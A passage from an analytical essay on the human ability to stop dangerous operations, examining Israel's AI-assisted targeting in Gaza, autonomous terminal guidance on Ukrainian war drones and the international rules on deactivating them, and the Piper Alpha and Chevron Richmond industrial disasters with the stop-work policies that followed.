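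Even a correct identification does not settle whether someone is a lawful target. The Lieber Institute, which studies the laws of war at the US Military Academy, points out that facial recognition can match a face to a name in a database but cannot determine whether the law protects that person as a civilian or a wounded fighter.

Errors also affected the estimate of how many civilians were nearby. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* summarises a Washington Post investigation of a plan to bomb 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software compared the number of active phones in the area with an estimate of its population. If less than 25% of the population seemed to be present, the software indicated that the bombing could go ahead. Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, so phones were likely to have dead batteries. If 40% of the residents had stayed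 but half of their phones had no power, the software would put the figure at 20% and indicate that it was safe to attack.

The population estimates may also have been wrong. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of an Israeli military website. The population figures in the data matched a census from ten years earlier. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but the data resembled press descriptions of the army's system for monitoring evacuations.

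*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it. According to TRT Haber's summary, when the army killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, a mistaken killing would appear in the army's records as a success and would give nobody a reason to suspect the software.

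### Is a veto exercised in seconds an override?

When B. removed a woman from the list, he overrode Lavender's classification. His check could not lead to an override for a civilian man, because he had no information that would have made him reject the name. He described himself as a "stamp of approval". He had the power to reject names but lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

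Formally, Lavender's users had to approve each attack before it went ahead. But the officers said that the army told them to treat Lavender's classification as an order. In practice, approval became the default, as in systems that act unless a person intervenes. Human Rights Watch warns that automation bias can lead people to trust such software too much. B. describes a different problem, in which the army had told officers that they did not need to check. Training them to be more sceptical would achieve little under the same instruction.

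Some defenders of the system say the army had no time for longer reviews. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* ("Who chooses the targets in Gaza?") summarises an opinion article by Amy Neustein on an Israeli news site. She points to the hostages, the threats on other fronts and foreign pressure to shorten the war. In her view, relying only on human checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. She adds that people also make biased decisions. B. similarly said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

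The figures cast doubt on the claim that there was no time. Reviewing 430 targets a day for four hours each would take 1,720 hours a day, or about 215 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Kochavi said that the army's targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Many of them had other work, and some targets would have needed more than four hours, so this is only a rough comparison. But the gap between 20 seconds and four hours is so large that the army could have reviewed targets much more thoroughly, if necessary by attacking fewer of them. One officer defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

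B.'s argument about grief has a similar weakness. A machine may apply a threshold without anger, but the people who set the threshold and decided how many civilians could die had also lived through the 7 October attack. All the officers said the attack had greatly influenced these policies.

Other writers argue that people, not the software, made the decisions. *Israel's Targeting AI*, another commentary from RUSI, argues that Israel's surveillance of Gaza gave those responsible for strikes nearly complete knowledge of conditions at the target and the expected casualties. Military lawyers had to sign off on every target, even when there were hundreds in a day. The commentary concludes that people generated, approved and struck every target with full knowledge and consent. One of +972 Magazine's own sources similarly said that "nothing happens by accident" and that the army knew how many civilians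 were in every home.

This reply is convincing about policy but less so about individual strikes. If the officers are right, commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and authorised the use of the lists anyway. They also chose how many civilian deaths to permit. Both decisions count as unwillingness to stop or slow the strikes. But commanders could know the error rate without knowing which names were wrong. Other officers contradict the claim of near-complete knowledge. B. said that in the first week they often could not tell whether people were at home, and +972 Magazine reports that bombs sometimes hit houses when the intended target was elsewhere.

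A longer review by more senior people would not necessarily have saved civilians. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft dropped 2,000-pound bombs on the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari. According to veterans' testimonies that Common Dreams summarises, intelligence staff knew he was in a tunnel but not which building was above him, so planners chose to bring down several occupied buildings. The veterans said that Biari was directing attacks on Israeli soldiers at the time and that the army feared he would escape. The chief of staff, who had the clearest authority to refuse, considered and approved the strike, which the IDF expected to kill or wound about 100 people. One veteran later put the number of dead at around 250.

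Penalties for careless approvals might have made officers more careful, but according to TRT Haber, the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had faced trial. Officers did face consequences for slowing down, according to one who worked in the targeting division, because his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. In the decision model's terms, such an officer bore almost none of the harm from a mistaken strike but lost something whenever he rejected a name.

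### AI-assisted targeting in other wars

*Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, an article in a Lithuanian military journal, is much more favourable to the Israeli tools, crediting them with transforming the tempo and precision of the campaign. The number of strikes supports the claim about tempo, but to judge precision we would need to know how many of the dead were people the army meant to kill.

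Israel has since relied heavily on digital systems in Iran and Lebanon. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's data unit, Matzpen, says that headquarters, pilots and ships now work from the same system and data. He is describing coordination between forces, which does not establish that AI selected any particular target.

The United States has its own targeting software, Project Maven. According to The Conversation, which cites Bloomberg's reporting, Maven began in 2017 as a program for analysing sensor data and now recommends targets. Neither account is an official finding that AI contributed to an unlawful or mistaken strike, and AI's role in such strikes in these wars remains unproven. To prove it, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended, what the analyst saw and how long the review lasted. Without that record, they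 could not rule out an old map, a false tip from an informant or a commander's deliberate choice as the cause.

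## Drones that keep attacking after the radio link is lost

Israeli officers in Gaza could reject a target that software had suggested, although some said they barely checked. A drone pilot in Ukraine who wants to call off an attack may be unable to, because enemy jamming has cut the radio link. Manufacturers have responded to jamming with *terminal guidance*, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight without the pilot's help. This makes the drone harder to stop, both for a jammer and for the pilot.

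### The last moment to abort

The typical attack drone at the front is a small, cheap aircraft that carries a camera and an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits. The pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and steers by radio. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings can also block the signal when the drone descends behind them. Without guidance, a drone that loses its link close to the target will usually miss.

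With terminal guidance, an attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the video, such as a military truck.
2. The pilot marks the truck, and the software stores its appearance.
3. The software finds the truck again in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if it moves.
4. The radio link fails.
5. The software keeps steering until the drone hits the truck and explodes.

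Until step 4, the pilot can cancel the attack by releasing the target or turning the drone away. The pilot therefore loses the ability to abort when the link fails, and cannot predict when that will happen. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the truck takes another 18 seconds to reach it. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 25 metres in that time, enough to reach the truck from a nearby house.

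Commands and video travel in opposite directions, and one can fail without the other. A jammer beside the target is close to the drone's receiver but far from the pilot's, so it may block the commands while the video still arrives. The pilot could then see a civilian approach the target but be unable to turn the drone away. If the video fails first, the pilot can still abort the attack but can't see whether a civilian has approached.

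In the first case nobody can stop the drone, and in the second nobody knows that it should be stopped. But somebody decided beforehand that the drone would continue after losing contact. An engineer could program it to break off instead, but then anyone with a jammer could call off the attack. An enemy would need a secret code to misuse Frankel's destruct command for nuclear missiles, whereas radio noise would be enough to stop this drone's attack. A unit that lets its drones fly on gives up the ability to stop them in order to hit the target, whereas a nuclear power might give it up to make a threat more credible.

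### How much both sides use it

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints, a unit needs an average of 6.7 drones per hit without guidance and 1.3 with it. Her estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and units may have used guided drones against easier targets or given them to better pilots. Even a gain half as large would give a unit a strong reason to accept the loss of control.

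Data on how many drones can keep attacking after losing the radio link are less complete. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was paying for 33,000 guidance kits from the software company Auterion, for delivery to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine hoped to build more than four million drones in 2025, so these kits would have equipped fewer than one in a hundred. Other companies sell similar equipment, so the true share is higher. Neither army publishes how many of its attacks end with software in control.

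Russia may have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, so no pilot would mark the truck in step 2. This claim comes from Russia's enemy, and even if it is accurate, it does not show how often the drone's users rely on that ability.

Strikes on unintended targets are harder to count than hits. Once the link fails completely, the crew receives no video, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone recorded, so the crew may not know what the drone hit unless a second drone was filming. If 75 of 100 guided drones hit trucks, but five of those are the wrong trucks, a crew that later sees 75 burning vehicles may count 75 successes. To find the five mistakes, investigators would need the last video frame before the link failed, the time of the failure and pictures of the wreck. Public hit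 rates do not come with these records, so they cannot show how often the software strikes the wrong target.

Even with a working link, operators may choose not to call off an attack. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with short-range drones in and around the city of Kherson. The crews followed their victims on live video, knew whom they were attacking, and chose to continue when they could have turned the drones away.

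### Ways to keep or replace the abort

Some drones use a glass fibre instead of a radio link. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies, and carries commands and video as light. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can abort the attack until just before impact. However, the fibre can snag or break, and its weight reduces the explosive charge the drone can carry. For example, if a drone can lift 3 kilograms, and the fibre and spool weigh 1 kilogram for every 10 kilometres, the drone can carry a 2-kilogram charge over 10 kilometres, a 1-kilogram charge over 20, and none over 30.

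Other designs still allow the pilot to lose control but add an automatic stop. The simplest is a timer. If the drone from the earlier example must hit within 30 seconds of losing contact, it can only strike targets within about 830 metres of where it lost contact. A timer therefore also limits the area the drone can attack, and it works even if the enemy jams the satellite navigation that the drone might otherwise need to locate itself. However, some targets will escape. The drone would need 45 seconds to catch a truck driving away at 60 kilometres an hour with a 500-metre lead.

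Engineers can also make the drone break off when it no longer recognises its target. Smoke, trees or camouflage nets would then make it abort some attacks needlessly. If it aborted one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, a 75% hit rate would fall to 60%, and a unit would need 1.7 drones for each hit instead of 1.3. Without guidance, it would need 6.7. On these figures, an army could use a cautious setting and keep most of the benefit of the software.

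| Design | Last moment for the pilot to abort | Automatic stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance alone | When the link fails | None | No protection if circumstances change |
| Guidance that breaks off when the link fails | When the link fails | Loss of contact | The enemy can stop the attack by jamming |
| Guidance with a timer or area limit | When the link fails | Limit reached | Some moving targets escape |
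| Guidance that breaks off when recognition fails | When the link fails | Target no longer recognised | Needless aborts |
| Fibre-optic control | Just before impact | None needed for jamming | Weight, range and broken fibres |

No automatic stop in the table would detect that the truck's crew had surrendered, because the truck would look the same.

### American policy and the Political Declaration

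The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Contract language that OpenAI published in early 2026 still referred to the 2023 version. Under that version, a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost contact cannot get that input, so it would have to stop once it exceeded its limits.

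The directive therefore requires an automatic stop. It also requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off, but it does not require a working radio link until impact. The 2012 version explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that had lost communications from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under that rule, a drone could have kept following the marked truck but could not have switched to another if it lost the first.

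The directive requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the laws of war, but it sets no specific condition under which an operator must use the stop control.

In 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Endorsing states agree that they should have safeguards against failures in military AI, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". A state could meet this commitment by having an off switch, even if it never used it.

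The sentence also covers only unintended behaviour. It doesn't cover a guided drone that hits the marked truck after a civilian has climbed in, because the drone has behaved as its makers intended.

### What the UN draft requires

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible new instrument. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, provides that states "should" ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism that makes them destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

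The "and/or" means the draft does not require a live override. A drone that lost its link and destroyed itself 30 seconds later would satisfy the clause, although nobody could have stopped it during those 30 seconds. The draft would also limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. Those limits would do little to stop a short attack on a marked truck, but they could restrict a drone that searches for targets on its own.

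The deactivation clause was still in the draft when the experts met for the last time, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In its statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed the clause among the parts that states should keep. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called the same group of measures essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

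According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft's clauses on limits and deactivation contained the word "can". They required that a user be able to do these things, "not that they necessarily do". The ICRC therefore considered the clauses a minimum that should not be weakened any further.

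States disagreed about whether even the ability should be compulsory. Israel wanted to introduce the list as measures that states could take "where appropriate", and Canada also did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that such wording could turn essential safeguards into options. China proposed that developers include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", and its delegate said that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when they lose their connection.

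### Does a marked truck count?

Rules on autonomous weapons apply to a guided drone only if it meets their definition. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. In the example, the pilot selects the truck and the software only completes the attack.

The definition had changed by the last day of the talks, when the chair put the group's understanding of it on record. According to a second United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said it covered weapons that chose their own targets from within a broad class, and he distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets that military personnel had chosen, such as a particular formation.

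This suggests that the definition covers a drone that can pick any truck in an area, but not one that can only follow the marked truck. A drone with both abilities would apparently be covered even on a flight where the pilot marked the target. A software update could bring a drone under the rules without visibly changing the aircraft, and an outside inspector would have difficulty telling which drones were covered.

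The distinction is reasonable if the main worry is that machines will choose whom to attack, but it doesn't cover whether a person can stop the attack. The pilot of the simpler drone also loses the ability to abort.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the agreed elements included a requirement of control and human judgment. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, so the earlier drafts may not match the final wording on deactivation. Russia welcomed the report but saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose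 its own forms of human control.

The Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations.

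The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision that a large majority supports. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on reporting by Reuters, says about 100 states at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. A treaty would restrict their armed forces, and none of them could be sure that every rival would obey it.

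### Who has to use the stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, already requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify what controls a weapon must have. The newer texts mostly describe a control without creating a duty to use it.

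| Rule | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone use it? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Not specified | Yes, once the mistake becomes apparent | Binding on parties to the treaty |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | The weapon must break off outside its limits, and operators must use appropriate care | Binding within the US military |
| Political Declaration | States should be able to deactivate a system | No specific duty | Not binding |
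| UN draft of December 2025 | States should provide deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | No specific duty | Not binding |

If the video shows a pilot that the truck is not a military one, or that the strike would cause excessive civilian harm, Article 57 requires the pilot to turn the drone away if that is still possible. If the video has failed, neither becomes apparent to the pilot, and the duty to cancel may never arise. An army could therefore reduce the number of attacks it has to cancel by buying weapons that send back less information, even if it bought them only to defeat jamming.

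Ireland tried to close this gap at the September meeting. Under its proposal, people would have to decide what the law required and then keep the ability to act on that decision "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore and Finland thought this could mean constant human control. Norway, which supported a version of the proposal, took it to mean only that if the law required someone to make a judgment at a certain moment, that person had to be able to apply that judgment to the weapon then.

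Pakistan's delegate argued that a careful decision before launch might not be enough. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the rule required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy it even if the weapon allowed little or no control after launch.

### The case for weapons without a live override

Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point after which an attack cannot be aborted. Nobody expects a gunner to recall an artillery shell, for example. On this view, a guided drone that flies on its own for 18 seconds towards a truck that a person has just identified is no worse than a shell that spends longer in the air. The drone may well be better, because it can follow the truck if the truck moves, while a shell lands where the gunner aimed.

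Finland added that software on board could call off an attack even after human control had ended. A drone with a recognition check can abort in this way, unlike a shell. Requiring a live link could also push armies towards less accurate weapons that cannot be jammed, including unguided artillery. If an army would otherwise fire 20 shells at the truck, a ban on terminal guidance might put more civilians in danger.

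In some situations, a person could not use the override even if the radio link worked perfectly. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, which would probably leave a human unable to intervene meaningfully. The Patriot crews of 2003 had up to a minute and still shot down friendly aircraft. Requiring a human override in such cases might add a button that nobody has time to use and give a false impression of safety.

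### The case against

The comparison with a shell becomes weaker the longer the weapon flies unsupervised. A drone that searches for half an hour is unsupervised for 100 times as long as the one in the example, and at the same speed it covers 50 kilometres. The person who launched it cannot know what will be in the place it attacks. Norway's delegate stressed that the duty of constant care under Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway also wanted a limit on how many attacks the weapon could make before someone had to authorise it again.

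Software can break off an attack only for reasons its developers anticipated and its sensors can detect. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target only while it briefly carries soldiers. The bus looks almost the same once it returns to civilian use, so a recognition check would let the attack continue. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

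People are even harder to classify, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, and the law then forbids attacking them. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, and it proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that do so. The 18-second drone also carries this risk if it targets a person, because 18 seconds is long enough for someone to raise their hands.

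These objections are strong against a drone that hunts for people or ordinary vehicles on its own, but much weaker against a short attack on a tank that a person has identified, especially if the drone has a timer and breaks off when it loses the tank. Any rule is difficult because both kinds of drone may use the same camera and processor, and because an army under heavy jamming benefits each time it lets the software fly the drone a little longer.

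## Piper Alpha, the Richmond refinery and the authority to stop work

On 6 July 1988, the managers of two North Sea oil platforms kept pumping while a neighbouring platform, Piper Alpha, burned. Unlike a drone pilot who has lost the radio link and cannot call off an attack, they could have shut down production. In 2012, about 40 people gathered around a leaking pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, while the unit kept running for more than two hours. Neither case involved an enemy, and some of the Richmond workers said they wanted to shut the unit down.

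### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

The oil company Occidental ran the Piper Alpha and Claymore platforms, and Texaco ran a third, Tartan. All three sent oil ashore through a shared pipeline system. At about 22.00 an explosion on Piper Alpha started a fire. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the explosion to a poor handover between shifts, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *New Piper B Reflects Piper A Safety Lessons*. One crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next crew, who didn't know this, tried to restart the pump.

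The explosion knocked out Piper's control room and main power supply. Claymore and Tartan were still producing. The Maritime Executive's *July 6 1988 The Piper Alpha Disaster* explains that the pressure in the shared system forced fresh oil back out of Piper's broken pipes and into the fire. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst a pipe full of high-pressure gas from Tartan. Two more gas lines burst at about 22.50 and 23.20, the second of which led to Claymore, according to IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261*. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* reports that 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two rescuers in a small boat.

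Piper's manager had no control over the other platforms. Each platform's own operator controlled its shutdown, as the news site BTW Media points out. The Maritime Executive reports that Claymore's manager kept pumping oil until the second explosion because Occidental's control centre had not given him permission to stop. Tartan's manager had instructions from his superior to continue.

According to The Maritime Executive, the procedure existed because restarting production would have taken several days and cost a great deal of money. The cost of stopping may therefore have affected the outcome even if neither manager thought about money that night, because it had influenced the rule about who could decide. On this account, the managers had the controls but believed someone else had the authority to use them.

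They may also have misunderstood the danger. Cullen concluded that the senior staff on both platforms had not been prepared for an emergency of this kind. A crew that has never practised for a fire on another platform may not realise that its own oil is feeding the fire.

It is uncertain how many lives an earlier shutdown would have saved. The Maritime Executive writes that the fire would have burnt out without oil from the neighbouring platforms. *Process Safety*, from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the amount of gas in the three high-pressure pipelines. Both explanations can be true, because the oil fire came first and helped to burst the gas pipes. But a shutdown would have had only about 20 minutes to starve the fire before the first pipe burst, and the oil already on Piper would have kept burning for part of that time.

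Gas would also have remained in the pipes after the flow stopped. *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) reports that a few days earlier the Claymore line had held gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch, nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure. Each pipeline had an emergency shutdown valve on Piper, but such a valve cannot hold back the gas if the pipe breaks between it and the seabed.

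### What changed after Cullen's inquiry

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted them all, according to the trade news site Energy Voice. He wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also oversaw production and so had a possible conflict of interest. He also recommended that operators prepare a "safety case" for each installation, a document that identifies its hazards and explains how the operator controls them.

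The HSE later used its power to stop production on Claymore. By then Talisman ran the platform, which had five serious leaks within eight weeks. Energy Voice reports that the HSE served a prohibition notice because Talisman had not taken proper measures to prevent fire and explosion. The regulator did not depend on Claymore's output, so it had much less to lose from a shutdown than the platform's manager would have had. However, a regulator that closes a platform weeks after a leak acts too slowly to help in the first 20 minutes of a fire.

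### The leak at Richmond

At about 15.50 on 6 August 2012, an operator at the Richmond refinery found a small puddle under a pipe and saw oil dripping from its insulation. The pipe carried light gas oil, a product similar to diesel, at nearly 340°C, hot enough to catch fire on contact with air. The operator saw that no valve could isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so the only way to stop the flow was to shut the unit down. The most detailed account of what followed is *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

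The supervisors counted about 40 drips a minute and decided that the leak was serious but did not require a shutdown. Inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed it would last until the next planned maintenance in 2016. The group therefore suspected local damage, perhaps where a support had rubbed against the pipe, and considered fitting a clamp. At about 17.00 the shift team leader ordered the flow to the line reduced by 5,000 barrels a day. At the time of the accident, about 10,800 barrels a day were flowing through the pipe.

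The measurements were misleading because they came from a neighbouring elbow, whose steel contained 0.16% silicon, while the leaking section contained only 0.01%. Steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast, so one piece of pipe can be dangerously thin while the next is sound. Some firefighters also believed the oil was at about 55°C.

To find the leak, the group decided to strip off the insulation while hot oil was still flowing:

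1. Firefighters pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole. The pipe moved, so they stopped. Tests later suggested that the pole may have punctured the thin metal.
2. Contractors built a scaffold under the leak, and two firefighters climbed it to cut the metal covering away.
3. White vapour appeared, and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire close to them. Other firefighters put the fire out.
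4. The crew then knocked off more insulation with jets of water. Oil began to spray from the pipe, and the managers finally decided to shut the unit down, a process that takes hours.

The pipe ruptured at about 18.30. A cloud of hot vapour enveloped 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All of them survived, including a firefighter whose engine was parked in the area the team had marked as safe. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20.

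The Chemical Safety Board concluded that there had been enough time to carry out an emergency shutdown, or at least to empty the leaking line. Several people had recommended a shutdown. One employee gave his opinion and walked away because he thought the decision belonged to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to reconsider, but operations managers told him the job was an emergency and had to be done immediately. He gave up because, in his words, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

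The managers who continued the work probably did not know how dangerous the pipe was. But they carried on even after the insulation caught fire, which was strong evidence that the work was unsafe. Their decision is closer to unwillingness to stop than anything in the accounts of Claymore and Tartan, although people who have settled on an explanation for a leak may be slow to abandon it.

Chevron also had earlier, cheaper opportunities to prevent the accident. In the previous ten years, its own specialists had recommended several times that the refinery inspect every section of the pipe or replace it with more resistant steel. The refinery could have done this during planned maintenance, when the unit was already shut down, but the specialists did not have the authority to approve or fund the work.

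### A right that workers seldom use for large decisions

Chevron already had a *stop-work authority* policy, which allowed anyone to halt work that seemed unsafe. The policy had four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. Richmond's workers had used it successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked in dangerous weather. Nobody formally used it on the day of the fire.

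Shutting down a crude oil unit interrupts a large part of a refinery and may mean contradicting a manager standing a few metres away, whereas telling a colleague to put on a harness delays one job for a few minutes. According to the Chemical Safety Board, workers hold back because they think someone more senior should decide, do not want to delay the work, or fear reprisals. It also blames groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves because everyone else seems to agree. The Richmond refinery's surveys showed that employees became less willing to use their authority to stop work between 2008 and 2010.

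The Board also cites a 2010 survey by the consultancy RAD Group of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services. The workers intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. Those who held back mainly worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the unsafe work. The survey covers everyday interventions between colleagues, so the rate for shutting down an entire unit is probably lower.

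Even a rate of 39% would give good protection if people decided independently. With five witnesses, the chance that at least one would intervene is

1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 92%.

If each witness had an independent chance of stopping the work, forty witnesses would make a stop almost certain. At Richmond, however, each person could see the others going along with the plan, so an additional witness may have made the plan look safer instead of adding another chance to stop it.

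There is less evidence about what happens to workers who do stop a job. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, which Perez cites for the federal right to refuse dangerous work, two men at an Ohio factory refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands. In 1980, almost six years later, the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected workers in their position. The Court added that workers who rely on this right risk dismissal or a reprimand if a court later finds they acted unreasonably.

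This case shows that punishment happens, but not how often. Workers may be afraid even where punishment is rare. A Glasgow professor argued in The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* that managers in the North Sea had controlled their workers through "fear, intimidation and apathy". That is one critic's opinion, but if employees believe this about their own company, a written promise of protection will have little effect.

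A stop-work policy can also shift blame to the people with the least power. After a fire killed four workers at the Tosco refinery in California in 1999, the company's management said the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Chemical Safety Board replied that good planning prevents more accidents, because by the time someone has to stop a job, contractors and equipment are waiting and the worker may have to defy a supervisor. The Board ranks stop-work authority below formal procedures as a safeguard. The policy is still useful for hazards that nobody foresaw, since procedures can't cover them.

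### California's refinery rule

Under federal law, a person who sees a hazard in a plant may not have the authority to shut the plant down. The law assigns emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while other employees can only refuse to do dangerous work themselves. A worker who refuses to climb a scaffold is safer, but the refusal does not stop the flow of oil. A federal safety inspector cannot close the plant either, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to order it.

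California narrowed this gap with a rule for oil refineries that took effect in October 2017. Employers must guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard. They must also guarantee the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. The Chemical Safety Board had proposed a stronger right, which would have let workers and their representatives stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened.

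| Arrangement | What any worker may do | Who decides whether the whole unit stops |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure | Qualified operators, under the employer's procedures |
| Chevron's policy in 2012 | Stop any unsafe work | Managers, in practice |
| California's rule | Recommend a shutdown | The qualified operator in charge |
| Chemical Safety Board's proposal | Stop unsafe work until the employer or regulator settles the matter | Not specified |

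Chevron's written policy gave ordinary workers more power than California's rule does. But when everyone has the right to stop work, each person can leave the decision to someone else. The employee who walked away at Richmond expected the head operator to decide. California's rule designates an operator in charge who understands the unit and must respond to a recommendation to shut it down. That operator can order a shutdown even if the managers disagree.

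The rule does not make the operator want to use this authority. He still works for the refinery, and he may bear only a small share of the harm from a fire because most of it may fall on people outside. The rule also does not correct bad information. An operator who believed the inspectors' measurements in 2012 might have kept the unit running even with the authority to shut it down.

### Toyota's cord

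Toyota made stopping an ordinary part of factory work. An assembly worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the line or, in some plants, presses a button. A light and a tune alert the team leader, who has until the car reaches a fixed point to solve the problem. If the leader solves it in time, a second pull cancels the alert and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

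The worker is therefore asking for help, and does not have to be certain that a stop is justified. If one pull in 20 leads to a one-minute stop, the average pull halts production for three seconds, compared with 60 if every pull stopped the line immediately. Because so little production is lost, managers can welcome many unnecessary pulls, and workers get used to making them.

A car factory in Fremont, California, suggests that the same people behave differently when managers treat stops differently. General Motors closed the factory in 1982, and it reopened two years later as NUMMI, a joint venture run on Toyota's methods. Most of the first workers came from the old plant, where supervisors had kept the line moving even when cars were defective. At NUMMI they pulled the cord to stop the line, and the cars' quality improved greatly. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cord, because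 Toyota also changed training, teamwork and the relationship with the union.

The method is also easier to use for defects than for disasters. Workers on a car line see small faults every day, so they get plenty of practice and soon learn whether they were right. A refinery worker may never need to shut down a unit in their career. Stopping a refinery the wrong way can also make it more dangerous, whereas a stationary car line is usually safe.

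### Stopping a plant in stages

A refinery unit, like a chemical plant, can become more dangerous after an abrupt halt. Operators have to reduce the feed, cool the equipment and empty or isolate its parts in a safe order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. US law also requires a court that closes a workplace because of imminent danger to allow a "safe and orderly" shutdown.

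A shutdown that takes hours has to begin early, when the evidence of danger is still weak. The managers at Richmond waited until oil was spraying from the pipe. By then the danger was obvious, but it was too late for a shutdown to prevent the fire.

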